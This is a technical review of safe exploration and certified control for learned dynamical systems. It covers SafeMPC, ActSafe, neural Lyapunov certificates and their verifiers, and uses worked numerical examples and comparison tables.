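In one dimension the ellipsoid is an interval. Suppose the system is x′ = 1.2x + u + g(x), with an error bar βσ of 0.02 and a slope of at most 0.1 for g. Under a fixed sequence of forces, an interval of half-width r grows to 1.3r + 0.02 at each step, so the first five half-widths are 0.02, 0.046, 0.080, 0.124 and 0.181. SafeMPC limits this growth by planning corrections as well as forces. If each action also subtracts the deviation from the predicted centre, the new half-width is only 0.3r + 0.02, and it levels off just below 0.029. The corrections use less than 0.03 units of the available force.

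### Why the plan must end in a safe set

A finite plan can respect every limit and still lead to a state from which a violation is unavoidable. Suppose that x must stay below 3, that forces lie between −0.4 and 0.4, and that g is zero. At x = 1.9, a force of 0.4 moves the system to 2.68. Even if the force is then held at −0.4, the next states are 2.82, 2.98 and 3.18. A planner that looks three steps ahead finds no violation, although after the first step no allowed force can keep x below 3.

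SafeMPC excludes such moves by requiring the last ellipsoid to lie inside a known safe set, where a backup policy can keep the system indefinitely. If the safe set is |x| ≤ 1, no three-step plan through 2.68 can end there, so the controller rejects the force.

If the optimizer fails to find a new plan at the next step, the controller carries out the rest of the old plan, which still ends in the safe set, and then switches to the backup policy. Koller and colleagues prove safety by induction on this rule. The system starts in the safe set, and from then on it always has either a new plan that returns there or the remainder of an old one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the state and the actions stay within their limits at all times. This guarantee holds even with a poor optimizer, though the controller then behaves more conservatively.

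This method needs no state grid because a single formula can establish that an ellipsoid respects a linear limit. Four state variables, each with an upper and a lower limit, require eight checks per planned step, or 32 for a four-step plan, compared with 26 billion grid points in the earlier calculation. The number of state variables still matters because the margin in step 3 is a box, and an ellipsoid enclosing a box in n dimensions must be √n times as wide as the box along each axis. This factor is 2 for four variables and about 3.5 for twelve, and it applies again at every planned step.

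In exchange, the controller has to solve a nonlinear optimization problem while the system is running, and the user has to supply the safe set and its backup policy. Koller and colleagues admit that these are hard to find for general systems, and suggest that learned stability regions could help. The workshop talk *Safe model-based learning for robot control* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2018) presents the two methods as parts of one framework, with Lyapunov functions for analysing stability and predictive control for collecting data. Certifying the safe set with the 2017 method would again require a grid, although only over a small region.

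### SafeMPC in simulation

The first test was a simulated pendulum with two state variables. The algorithm began with 25 measurements from inside the safe set, then selected the most informative states from which it could still return to that set. With a one-step plan, it could go only one step beyond the safe set and soon stopped gaining information. Four steps worked best. With five, the predicted sets grew so large that exploration became too cautious. The interval example has the same limit. If the error bar is 0.1 instead of 0.02 and the plan contains no corrections, the half-width reaches 0.90 after five steps and 1.28 after six, so the predicted interval for a six-step plan cannot fit inside |x| ≤ 1, wherever the plan starts.

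Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) add a task with a reward in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated cart has to travel from −2 to 2.6 on a rail that ends at 3, without letting its pole fall. The system has four state variables, and the learner starts with no data.

The controller now makes two plans at once, and both must start with the same action. One is a short return plan with guaranteed bounds. The other looks further ahead, uses rougher predictions and aims for good performance. The controller plans them together because the safe action nearest to the best unsafe one may be useless. In the paper's example, a system on the integers can move left, stay or move right. Ignoring safety, the best action is to move left, into a forbidden state. The nearest permitted action is to stay, which leaves the system stuck forever,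 even though moving right would have reached the best safe state.

The baseline, cautious model predictive control, used approximate probability constraints and had no return plan. The costs below are from the final episode, averaged over the successful runs only.

| Steps in the performance plan | Failures, cautious control | Cost, cautious control | Failures, SafeMPC | Cost, SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
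| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

Safety reduced performance by only about 7% with a 15-step plan, but by much more with shorter plans. Without a performance plan, the learner found no reasonable strategy. The failure rates are consistent with 42, 5 and 9 failures in 48 runs (eight episodes, repeated six times). Even zero failures in 48 independent runs would be compatible with a failure rate of about 6% at 95% confidence, and runs within one repetition are not independent.

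The tests also used information that would not be available on a real machine. For the pendulum, the safe set was a conservative subset of the backup policy's true region of attraction. For the cart-pole, Koller and colleagues designed the backup policy from a linearization of the true system. They also fixed β at 2, as in the 2017 experiment, so the error bars don't have the joint coverage that the safety proof assumes.

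The 2019 paper weakens one requirement by allowing the system to leave the safe set under the backup policy, provided that it never breaks the actual limits. This helps because a polytope cut out of a region of attraction need not be invariant, so a trajectory can leave it before converging.

### Exploring with whole policies

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) objects that the 2017 method needs a simulator that can start from any state and action. It also finds predictive control too computationally demanding to run in real time, while Koller and colleagues expect carefully optimized code to run fast enough. *ActSafe* shares many theorists' objection that SafeMPC has no proof that it ever finds a near-optimal policy.

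ActSafe picks one policy, runs it for an episode of T steps and then updates its model, so it only uses data from states that the system reaches. Its safety requirement is weaker than SafeMPC's. The expected total cost of each episode must stay within a budget d, which allows individual violations. In return, ActSafe allows Gaussian noise in the dynamics and needs no Lyapunov function or terminal set. It does need at least one initial policy that meets the budget.

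The theoretical algorithm keeps every dynamics function that lies within the error bars of all rounds so far. For each policy, it computes the highest expected cost under any of these functions. It admits a new policy π if some policy π′ that it has already admitted satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where P is the highest plausible cost and D limits how much the cost can rise when the actions change from those of π′ to those of π. Among the admitted policies, it runs the one whose episode would pass through the most uncertain states. These data shrink the error bars and lower P, which makes room for more policies. After a fixed number of episodes the algorithm stops exploring and maximizes reward.

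As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's policy meets the budget. After enough episodes, the algorithm also comes within ε of the best policy it could reach through a given number of such expansions.

These guarantees are very conservative. D contains a term that grows with T² and shrinks as the noise grows, because noise blurs the difference between two similar actions. The paper's Safety Gym experiments use T = 1,000 and d = 25. With these values, and assuming a noise level of 0.1, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and costs of at most 1 per step, even starting from a policy that never incurs any cost, the guarantee covers only policies whose actions differ from that policy's by at most about 2.5 millionths on average. The bound on the number of episodes contains the factor T⁶, so doubling the episode length raises it at least 64-fold. As and colleagues acknowledge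 that the algorithm is difficult to implement for continuous states and actions.

Their practical version therefore drops D and accepts any policy whose highest plausible cost is within the budget. They describe the resulting set as a subset of the theoretical one, but that doesn't follow from the definitions, since a policy can meet this condition and still be far from every policy admitted so far. Safety doesn't depend on the subset claim, because if the true dynamics are among the plausible ones, the true cost cannot exceed the highest plausible cost.

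The ActSafe paper tested the method with Gaussian processes on a simulated pendulum with a speed limit and on a cart and pole with a limit on the cart's position. ActSafe stayed within the limits in both tasks over ten episodes. A version that planned with the mean prediction alone violated them, as did OPAX, an exploration method without safety constraints. Both reached higher rewards than ActSafe afterwards. Even the Gaussian-process version of ActSafe approximates the theory, because it replaces the constraint with a large penalty and estimates the largest plausible violation from a finite number of sampled trajectories, which can miss the worst one.

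### The neural network version

Kushwaha and Biron identify high-dimensional and partially observed systems as the main barrier to scaling certificate-based methods. ActSafe's second version is designed for such systems. It learns from camera images, and its policy has 750,000 parameters.

An ensemble of neural networks replaces the Gaussian process. Each network predicts the next state, and the variance of their predictions serves as the uncertainty. The planner adds λ times this uncertainty to the predicted cost. Earlier work showed that a suitable λ makes the sum a pessimistic estimate, but As and colleagues treat λ as a parameter to tune.

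Disagreement among networks does not provide the kind of error bar the theorem requires. If three networks predict 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and the true value is 2.0, their standard deviation is about 0.08, but the error of their mean is 1.0. Networks with the same architecture and training data can easily share such an error, especially in states that none of the data cover. For neural models, As and colleagues refer to an existing recalibration method, which adjusts the error bars until, for example, 90% of them contain the observed outcomes. The safety theorem needs joint coverage, whereas this method gives coverage only on average over the data.

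The neural version doesn't start safely either. As and colleagues consider safety with randomly initialized networks impractical without prior knowledge, so the learner first collects 200,000 steps of data (200 episodes, or 4% of the training budget) during which violations don't count. They compare this period to supervised data collection in a controlled setting. Training a physical robot this way would require such a setting.

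After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than three other learners on navigation tasks in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots. Its reward was slightly below that of LAMBDA, the strongest of the three. On three harder tasks with sparse rewards, it exceeded the budget once. All these constraint costs are averages over episodes.

In another experiment, As and colleagues trained the learner for 300,000 steps in one simulator, then changed the motor gearing or the floor damping. Without pessimism and the special constraint-handling optimizer, the policy did not always stay safe after the change. Using both sometimes reduced its reward. The experiments give good evidence that pessimism reduces violations in the neural version, but the theorem doesn't cover that version.

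### Work since 2025

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) returns to planning with a terminal set. Every plan must end in the safe set under all dynamics that are still plausible. The analysis compares a pessimistic set of policies, which are safe under all plausible dynamics, with an optimistic set that future data might show to be safe. The method can't reach safe policies that are disconnected from those it already has. For example, a robot may be able to pass an obstacle safely on either side, while every policy in between hits it. If it starts out passing on the left, it can't switch to passing on the right through small safe changes. ActSafe's theorem has the same restriction because it admits new policies only near old ones.

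*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) relies on a single conservative policy available before learning starts. The agent explores freely and switches to this policy only when it must, so the policy plays much the same role as SafeMPC's backup policy. The proof bounds the regret, meaning the reward lost in comparison with the best safe policy. Part of this regret comes from unnecessary switches, which happen when an action of the best safe policy counts as unsafe only because the model is still uncertain. The proof relates the loss from these switches to the model's uncertainty along the trajectory, so this loss should shrink as the model improves.

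### What the error bars assume

For Gaussian processes, SafeMPC and ActSafe take over the norm assumption of 2017: the unknown function has a norm of at most B in the kernel's function space. This space contains weighted sums of kernel bumps,

g(z) = Σᵢ aᵢk(z, zᵢ), with ‖g‖² = Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where z is a state-action pair, and limits of such sums.

With a kernel of height 1, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1, and the sum of two such bumps far apart has norm 1.41. Two bumps of heights 5 and −5 nearly cancel if their centres are so close that k between them is 0.98. With the standard smooth kernel, their sum never rises above about 0.61, yet its norm is also 1. A steep wiggle therefore has a larger norm than a broad bump of the same height.

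Koller and colleagues take the width of the error bars from the 2017 paper:

β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here λ is the noise level, not ActSafe's weight, and γ measures how much information the measurements can provide about g. With λ = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, β is about 2.5 for B = 1 and 6.5 for B = 5. Since β is always larger than B, this formula can justify a fixed β of 2 only if B is below 2.

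Data can show that B is too small, but never that it is large enough. To see why, suppose that the measurements have no noise, and let s be the function with the smallest norm that passes through all of them. This is also the Gaussian process's prediction. For any unmeasured point z*, define

r(z) = [k(z, z*) − Σᵢ wᵢk(z, zᵢ)]/σ(z*),

with weights wᵢ that make r zero at every measured point. This function has norm 1 and equals σ(z*) at z*. For any number M, the function s + Mr fits the data as perfectly as s does, but at z* it lies M standard deviations away from the prediction. Its norm is √(‖s‖² + M²). If s has norm 1 and the true bound is 5, the prediction can be wrong by √24, or about 4.9, standard deviations without any sign of it in the data. Noise only makes the norm harder to determine.

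The theorems are meant to exclude the case where the model's worst errors occur exactly where nobody has measured. Most real systems won't behave this way, but the theorems can rule it out only if B comes from knowledge of the system. Choosing B from such knowledge is hard because the norm it bounds has no direct physical meaning and depends on the kernel. An engineer may know a motor's maximum torque but is unlikely to know the norm of its friction curve under a particular kernel. With the wrong kernel, there may be no finite B. For example, dry friction reverses direction at zero velocity, which puts a kink in the dynamics that an infinitely smooth kernel can't represent with a finite norm.

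### What safer bounds cost

The simplest repair is to choose a very large B. In the worked example of the 2017 method, the test at |x| = 1 passes with an uncertainty σ of up to about 0.087 if β is 2, but only up to 0.027 if β is 6.5. If σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of measurements, the learner needs more than ten times as many measurements to pass the test with the larger β.

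Another option is to replace the norm with a Lipschitz constant L and a strict limit on the measurement noise. The error at a state is then at most LD plus the noise limit, where D is the distance from that state to a measurement. Data can't confirm an upper bound on L either, but L has a physical meaning, such as how quickly a force can change with speed, so an engineer is more likely to be able to supply a bound.

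This bound needs far more data than one based on the norm assumption, which allows information from distant measurements to be combined. With L = 1 and noise of at most 0.01, an error of 0.05 requires a measurement within 0.04 of every state and action. If each variable has a range of 2, and distance means the largest difference in any variable, this takes 25 measurements for one variable and 15,625 for a pendulum with two state variables and one action. A cart and pole with four state variables and one action would need almost 10 million.

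Koller and colleagues propose a partial fix for SafeMPC in which the controller linearizes the Gaussian process's prediction as well as the prior model. The controller then needs Lipschitz constants only for known functions, which removes the unknown constant L_g. However, the error bars must hold across the whole ellipsoid, not just at its centre, so the method depends even more on their calibration.

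### Which assumptions of 2017 remain

SafeMPC and the theoretical version of ActSafe both keep three assumptions from Berkenkamp et al. (2017): full observation of the state, known Lipschitz constants and calibrated error bars. The neural version of ActSafe drops all three, so the safety proof does not cover it.

| 2017 assumption | Koller and colleagues (SafeMPC) | ActSafe, theory | ActSafe, neural version |
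|---|---|---|---|
| Known prior model | Keeps | Drops | Replaces with warm-up data |
| Deterministic dynamics | Keeps | Drops, allows Gaussian noise | Drops |
| Full observation of the state | Keeps | Keeps | Drops, uses images |
| Known Lipschitz constants | Keeps, with a variant that needs only those of known functions | Keeps for dynamics and cost | Drops |
| Calibrated error bars | Keeps | Keeps | Replaces with disagreement between networks |
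| Given Lyapunov function | Replaces with a terminal safe set | Replaces with a cost budget | Replaces with a cost budget |
| Initial stabilizing policy | Replaces with a backup policy for the safe set | Replaces with a policy that meets the budget | Replaces with a warm-up that may be unsafe |

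## Certificates checked by computer

SafeMPC and ActSafe derive safety from the error bars of a learned model. Other researchers usually start from known equations for the system and learn the Lyapunov function, often together with the controller. A verifier then checks the result over a whole region of states. As in the 2017 method, the guarantee comes from this check, not the training.

### Fitting the certificate to the region of attraction

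The level sets of a quadratic Lyapunov function of two variables are ellipses, but the region of attraction of a pendulum with limited torque is not an ellipse. The largest ellipse that passes the test can therefore leave out much of the region. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) use a neural network to learn the shape instead.

Their certificate is v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), the sum of the squared outputs of a network φ. This is never negative, so v is a valid candidate if φ is zero only at the goal. To ensure this, every layer must map only zero to zero. A layer multiplies its input z by a weight matrix and applies an activation function to each entry. Richards and colleagues build the upper part of the matrix as GᵀG + εI, where G contains the trainable numbers and ε is positive. Then

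zᵀ(GᵀG + εI)z = |Gz|² + ε|z|² > 0

for every z other than 0, so the product cannot be zero. The activation function must also be zero only at zero. The function tanh has this property, while ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not. With this design v is positive away from the goal whatever values the training produces, and only the decrease condition remains to be checked.

Richards and colleagues used tanh in their design, so Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) are mistaken when they object, in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, that it rules out tanh too. Their other objection, that Lipschitz bounds make the subsequent check conservative, is fair.

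Training works like a classification problem. The algorithm starts with a certified level set v ≤ c and samples states from a somewhat larger one. It simulates the system from each sample for a fixed number of steps. If the system ends in the certified set, from which it converges, the sampled state is labeled safe. Otherwise it is labeled unsafe. Gradient descent then reshapes v so that the level v = 1 separates the two classes, with a penalty for safe states from which v increases. Finally, the algorithm uses the grid test of the 2017 method to find the largest level set that passes, and the cycle repeats. The certified set may shrink between rounds and is not guaranteed to ever fill the region of attraction.

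This method needs a fixed policy, a Lipschitz constant for the closed loop and a way to compute the next state from any state, but not a formula for the dynamics. However, some of the simulated trajectories start from states where the pendulum falls, so the learner cannot collect them safely on a real machine. Richards and colleagues suggest simulating them with the mean prediction of a Gaussian process.

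The method was tested on a simulated pendulum with a torque limit, controlled by a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the linear controller that minimizes a quadratic cost for the linearized system. After 18 rounds, the certified set covered most of the true region of attraction. The LQR's quadratic Lyapunov function certified a smaller set, and so did a sixth-degree polynomial from sum-of-squares programming, an optimization method for polynomial systems. The polynomial did badly because sum-of-squares programming cannot represent the torque limit, so the polynomial was optimized for a pendulum without one.

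### Learning from counterexamples

Chang, Roohi and Gao, in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), train the controller and the certificate together for a system with known equations. Their approach alternates between a learner and a verifier:

1. The learner samples states from a chosen region and adjusts both networks until the Lyapunov conditions hold at the samples.
2. The verifier searches the whole region for a counterexample, a state where v is not positive or does not fall.
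3. If it finds one, the learner adds it to the samples and trains again.
4. If it proves that there is none, the loop ends, and the largest level set inside the region is the certified region of attraction.

In continuous time, the learner can reduce the average over the samples of

max(0, −v(x)) + max(0, dv/dt).

This is zero when both conditions hold at every sample. In practice, a small margin added to both terms makes the inequalities strict.

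Step 4 needs a level set because the system can leave a box even if v decreases throughout it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, choose the level for discrete-time systems by first surrounding the box with a layer wide enough to contain every state outside the box that the system can reach in one step from inside it. Let c* be the lowest value of v in this layer. A trajectory that starts in the box with v below c* cannot land in the layer, because v would have to rise.

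The loop may never end. Suppose the designer wants a certificate on |x| ≤ 2.5 for the earlier system x′ = 1.2x + u, with forces between −0.4 and 0.4. Samples up to 1.5 can all pass, but the verifier might then return x = 2.3, from which even the strongest force leads to 2.36. More training cannot fix this, so the designer has to choose a smaller region. The loop also fails to end if the networks are too small or the verifier's bounds are too loose, so the designer can't tell from the failure alone which problem caused it.

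Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that joint training from random networks often fails. They therefore first train the controller to imitate an LQR, then adapt the certificate to this controller, and finally train both together. They also look for counterexamples by gradient ascent, moving random states in the direction that increases the violation. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) adds a particle swarm, which needs no gradients, and a network that generates candidate states. These searches require much less computation than a verifier, but only the verifier can prove that no counterexample exists.

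### An interval check by hand

Interval arithmetic can prove a condition for infinitely many states at once. If the inputs of a network layer with weights W and biases b lie in intervals with centres m and radii r, its weighted sums lie in intervals with centres Wm + b and radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying ReLU to both ends of each interval gives bounds on the next layer's inputs.

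Take x′ = 1.2x + u again, with a small network as policy, u = −0.4·ReLU(x) + 0.4·ReLU(−x). This is another way to write u = −0.4x. The certificate is v(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), or |x|. To prove that v falls from every state between 0.5 and 0.6:

1. ReLU(x) lies between 0.5 and 0.6, and ReLU(−x) is 0.
2. The action u therefore lies between −0.24 and −0.20.
3. Since 1.2x lies between 0.60 and 0.72, x′ lies between 0.36 and 0.52.
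4. So v(x′) is at most 0.52, while v(x) is at least 0.50.

The check fails because these bounds allow v to rise by 0.02. v actually changes by −0.2x, so it falls by at least 0.1 everywhere in the interval. The bound is loose because step 3 combines the largest x with the action for the smallest x.

Splitting the interval solves the problem. Between 0.50 and 0.55, x′ is at most 0.66 − 0.20 = 0.46, which is below 0.50. Between 0.55 and 0.60, it is at most 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.50, which is below 0.55. Both halves pass, so v falls from every state in the original interval.

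### Three kinds of verifier

**Satisfiability solving with a tolerance** automates this procedure. The solver receives the negated claim, that some state in the region violates the conditions. It splits the region into boxes and discards each box in which interval bounds rule out a violation. If no boxes remain, the certificate is proved. If a box is still undecided when its width falls below the tolerance, the solver returns it as a possible counterexample, even though it may contain no violation. With a tolerance of 0.2, for example, the solver would return the interval from 0.5 to 0.6 without splitting it.

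Chang and colleagues use a solver of this kind called dReal, which can handle sines and tanh functions. It needs a bounded region because, as Hu and colleagues point out, the question is undecidable for such functions over an unbounded one. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) observe that researchers have often had to choose networks that the verifier could handle. *Neural Lyapunov Control*, for instance, uses networks with two layers.

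**Mixed-integer programming** suits ReLU networks, because each ReLU is either on or off. Suppose its input y lies between l < 0 and h > 0. The verifier introduces an output z, an auxiliary variable s and a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, with

y = z − s, 0 ≤ z ≤ ha, 0 ≤ s ≤ −l(1 − a).

If a = 1, then s = 0 and the output equals the input. If a = 0, the output is 0 and the input cannot be positive. These constraints describe the ReLU exactly, so the solver can maximize v(x′) − v(x) over a box. If the maximum is negative, the decrease condition holds throughout the box.

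*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to systems whose dynamics are a neural network. For other dynamics, Ledesma Martin and Pauli enclose f between two linear functions in each box, so the computed maximum is an upper bound on the true one. The difficulty is the number of on-off combinations. Thirty undecided ReLUs have about a billion, although the solver can usually exclude most of them without trying each one.

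**Bound propagation with branch-and-bound** carries linear functions of x through the network instead of fixed numbers. In the hand-worked example, this keeps u = −0.4x for the whole interval, so x′ = 0.8x. The change in v is then −0.2x, which is at most −0.1, so the check passes without a split. Where a ReLU can be on or off, the verifier bounds it above and below with straight lines. Between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU(y) is at most 0.5y + 0.5. Branch-and-bound then splits the boxes in which the bounds are too loose to decide the check.

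A graphics processor can do these calculations for many boxes at once. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach. Certified training, the subject of a 2026 paper by Shi, Li and colleagues, uses the bounds during learning. It reduces the worst violation that the bounds allow across a box, rather than the violation at sampled states, which favours networks that are easier to verify.

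### Verification time

Wei and colleagues compare dReal, the bound-propagation program α,β-CROWN and their own branch-and-bound algorithm on the same certificates. They use Lipschitz networks, whose design limits how steep the learned function can be. They use this limit to derive bounds on the second and third derivatives.

Bounding a function's curvature as well as its slope reduces the number of boxes a verifier must check. If only the maximum slope is known, the uncertainty about the function's minimum in a box is proportional to the box's width. If the slope at the centre and the maximum curvature are also known, the uncertainty is proportional to the square of the width. For n state variables and tolerance δ, the worst-case number of boxes grows as (1/δ)ⁿ with the slope bound alone and as (1/δ)ⁿᐟ² with both bounds. For eight variables, halving δ multiplies the first number by 256 and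 the second by 16.

The table gives the mean time to check the decrease condition for a two-layer certificate. The column for Wei and colleagues shows times on a graphics processor.

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | about 16 minutes, two of four runs timed out | 4.4 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | 3.8 seconds | numerical error | 1.9 seconds |
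| Third-order system | 3 | about 2 minutes, three of four runs timed out | numerical error | 1.3 seconds |
| Cart and pole | 4 | over 4 hours | numerical error | 13 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | over 6 hours | numerical error | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 hours | internal error | 9.5 hours |

The comparison somewhat favours the new algorithm because the networks were designed for its bounds. α,β-CROWN ran into errors, so its speed when working properly remains largely unknown. On an ordinary processor, the new algorithm took 89 seconds for the cart and pole, so its advantage over dReal is not simply due to better hardware.

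An eight-variable proof is a large advance on the 2017 grid test, which would need about 1.7 × 10²³ points for eight variables at the spacing used in the earlier table. But proof time still rises steeply, by 38-fold from four variables to six and 68-fold from six to eight. Two more 68-fold increases would bring the time for a twelve-variable drone to about five years, though this is only a rough guide because the trend compares different systems.

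### The size of the certified regions

| Study | System (state variables) | Learned certificate | Classical baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and colleagues | Pendulum (2) | most of the true region | less, for a quadratic function and a polynomial |
| Wei and colleagues | Pendulum (2) | 72–75% of the state space | 23% |
| Wei and colleagues | Unicycle on a circular path (2) | 62–64% of the state space | 51% |
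| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Pendulum (2) | area 132, or 821 after expansion | 60, or 324 after expansion |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Vehicle on a circular path (2) | area 13.6, or 24.2 after expansion | 12.1, or 55.8 after expansion |
| Bechihi and Kapnopoulos | Van der Pol oscillator (2) | close to the true region | smaller |

Wei and colleagues compared their new controller with an LQR baseline and with *Neural Lyapunov Control*, which certified 29% of the state space for the pendulum and 44% for the unicycle, less than the LQR's 51%. A neural certificate therefore does not guarantee a larger region. In 200 simulated pendulum runs from the edge of the new certified region, the new controller settled in 9.7 seconds on average, compared with 11.4 for the LQR and 8.5 for *Neural Lyapunov Control*. It also used the least control effort of the three.

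The certificate in the table for Ledesma Martin and Pauli is a Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, v(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|². The network G changes every distance between two states by a factor between μ and ν, which gives

½μ²|x|² ≤ v(x) ≤ ½ν²|x|².

With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, the edge of a level set can be at most four times as far from the goal in one direction as in another. This restriction seems to help, because when ν was reduced to 1 in single runs, lowering the limit to two times, the expanded area rose from 558 to 1,511 for the pendulum and from 19.5 to 27.1 for the vehicle.

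The expansion in the table requires no further training. The verifier checks one ring after another around the original box until a ring fails. On the vehicle task, the quadratic function's final area was more than twice that of the neural one, although its initial area was slightly smaller. The quadratic function was also faster, taking 73 seconds for a complete vehicle run, including training, compared with 156 for the network. For the pendulum, the times were 159 and 259 seconds.

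These pendulums are easier to control than the one in the 2017 paper, which falls once it leans too far. In the tests by Ledesma Martin and Pauli, gravity exerts a torque of at most 0.74 newton metres and the motor can deliver 6. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, the figures are 9.8 and 15. Both motors can hold the pendulum at any angle, so these results don't show how well the methods would work with a weak motor.

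### Disturbances, data and noise

Of the certificates discussed so far, only those of Wei and colleagues allow for disturbances in the dynamics. The disturbance is unknown but has a known limit, which may depend on the state. The Lyapunov function must decrease under every disturbance within that limit.

Very close to the goal, some permitted disturbances can keep the Lyapunov function v from decreasing. For example, if ẋ = −x + d with |d| ≤ 0.1 and v = x², the rate of change of v is −2x² + 2xd, which is negative for every permitted d only if |x| > 0.1. The theorem therefore guarantees that the system stays in the certified level set and ends up near the goal, but not that it converges to the goal.

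The same proof can cover an imperfect model, because the model's error can be treated as a disturbance. The limit on that error might come from a Gaussian process, whose error bars again depend on the norm bound B. Wei and colleagues stress that they do not certify unknown dynamics, and they leave finding the limit to others.

Hu and colleagues learn the dynamics from data under a different assumption, that ẋ = AZ(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions and A is a matrix of unknown numbers. If the measurements are exact and varied enough, linear algebra recovers A exactly. The verifier can then use the recovered equations.

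Their method produced certificates for two simulated systems with three state variables, the chaotic Lorenz system and a magnet that levitates an iron ball. In both cases, the list Z contained exactly the terms that appear in the true equations. This leaves 18 unknown numbers for the Lorenz system, which six suitable measurements would be enough to find, although Hu and colleagues used 300. The method permits extra functions in Z, but omitting a needed one would invalidate the proof.

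Measurement errors mean that many matrices could fit the data, and the certificate must hold for all of them. Suppose ẋ = ax + u, the measured rate at x = 1 without control is 0.5, and the error is at most 0.1. Then a lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The policy u = −x stabilizes the system for all these values, but u = −0.5x does so only if a is below 0.5. Hu and colleagues derive a single inequality that implies the decrease condition for every matrix consistent with the data, given a bound on the total measurement error.

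If the random noise is unbounded, no policy can make v fall at every step, so stochastic certificates require only that the expected value of v fall. An example is the system x′ = 0.8x + w, where w is independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.06. With v = x², the expected next value of v is 0.64x² + 0.0036, which is below x² when |x| is above 0.1.

A standard inequality for such processes bounds the probability that v reaches a level c before the system reaches |x| ≤ 0.1. The bound is v(x₀)/c, where x₀ is the starting state. From x₀ = 0.3, the probability of reaching |x| = 1 first is therefore at most 9%. For normally distributed noise, the true probability is far smaller. However, the bound stops applying once the system reaches |x| ≤ 0.1. Noise can then push the system out again, and each time this happens it could go on to reach |x| = 1.

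### Certifying a policy that already exists

Training a controller together with its certificate can make the certificate easier to prove. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not train the policy for this. The policy's value function, the kind of candidate used in the 2017 experiment, may rise on the way to the goal because of discounting, whereas a Lyapunov function must decrease.

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, add a learned correction to the value function and relax the decrease condition. In a simple form, the relaxed condition is

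w₁v(x₁) + w₂v(x₂) + … + w_M v(x_M) < v(x₀),

where xᵢ is the state after i steps and the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. A weighted average of the next M values must be below the present value, so at least one of them must be too. The same argument then applies from that state. If the condition holds at every state the system visits in a bounded region, v keeps reaching new lows and tends to zero. The temporary rises also die out, since they last fewer than M steps and the dynamics are continuous.

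For example, a system has two state variables, p and q, that update as p′ = 1.5q and q′ = 0.4p, and v = p² + q². From p = 0, q = 1, the system moves to p = 1.5, q = 0, so v rises from 1 to 2.25 and the ordinary condition fails. After the next step, v falls to 0.36. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the average of 2.25 and 0.36 is 0.738, which is below the starting value of 1. From any state, the weighted average is 0.32p² + 0.738q², so the relaxed condition holds everywhere except at the goal.

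In this case p² + 4q² would satisfy the ordinary condition. For a neural network policy, such a function may be much harder to find, and the relaxed condition accepts more candidates.

The drawback is that a level set no longer confines the system. In the example, the state moves from a distance of 1 to a distance of 1.5 before it returns. If there were a wall at 1.2, the certificate would still prove convergence for the equations, but the machine would hit the wall. A safety proof would have to bound these excursions separately. The check is also harder, because the verifier has to pass its bounds through the policy and the dynamics M times, and the bounds usually get looser each time.

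### The states nearest the goal

Verifiers have the same difficulty near the goal as the 2017 grid test, because v falls by very little there. For the interval from a to a + w, the hand-worked check bounds the change in v by 1.2w − 0.2a. The check therefore passes only if w is less than a/6, so the intervals must get narrower towards the goal. Covering the states from 0.01 to 1 takes 30 intervals, and each further factor of ten towards the goal takes 15 more. An interval that contains the goal never passes, however narrow it is.

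Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave a small neighbourhood of the goal unchecked, and acknowledge that they therefore do not prove convergence to it. Wei and colleagues exclude a ball of radius 0.3 for the pendulum, but this matters less because the disturbances they consider rule out exact convergence anyway.

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos construct the certificate so that the proof near the goal can be done by hand. They study systems without a controller to train, and use

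v(x) = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀPx.

They choose P to cancel the leading part of the network term and replace it with a quadratic function that decreases for the linearized system. Near the goal, the rate of change of v is then −α|x|², with α > 0, plus terms that shrink faster than |x|². A formula gives the radius within which the first term dominates. In their experiments, dReal has to check only states more than 10⁻⁴ away from the goal. The construction requires smooth dynamics with a stable linearization.

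Hu and colleagues use two certificates. A neural certificate shows that the system enters a small ball around the goal, and a quadratic one covers its behavior inside that ball. The two can be combined if the ball's radius is below a threshold that depends on how strongly the closed-loop dynamics curve. The radius is 0.1 and the threshold 0.83 for the Lorenz system. For the levitating-ball system, the radius is 0.04 and the threshold 0.062, in scaled coordinates.

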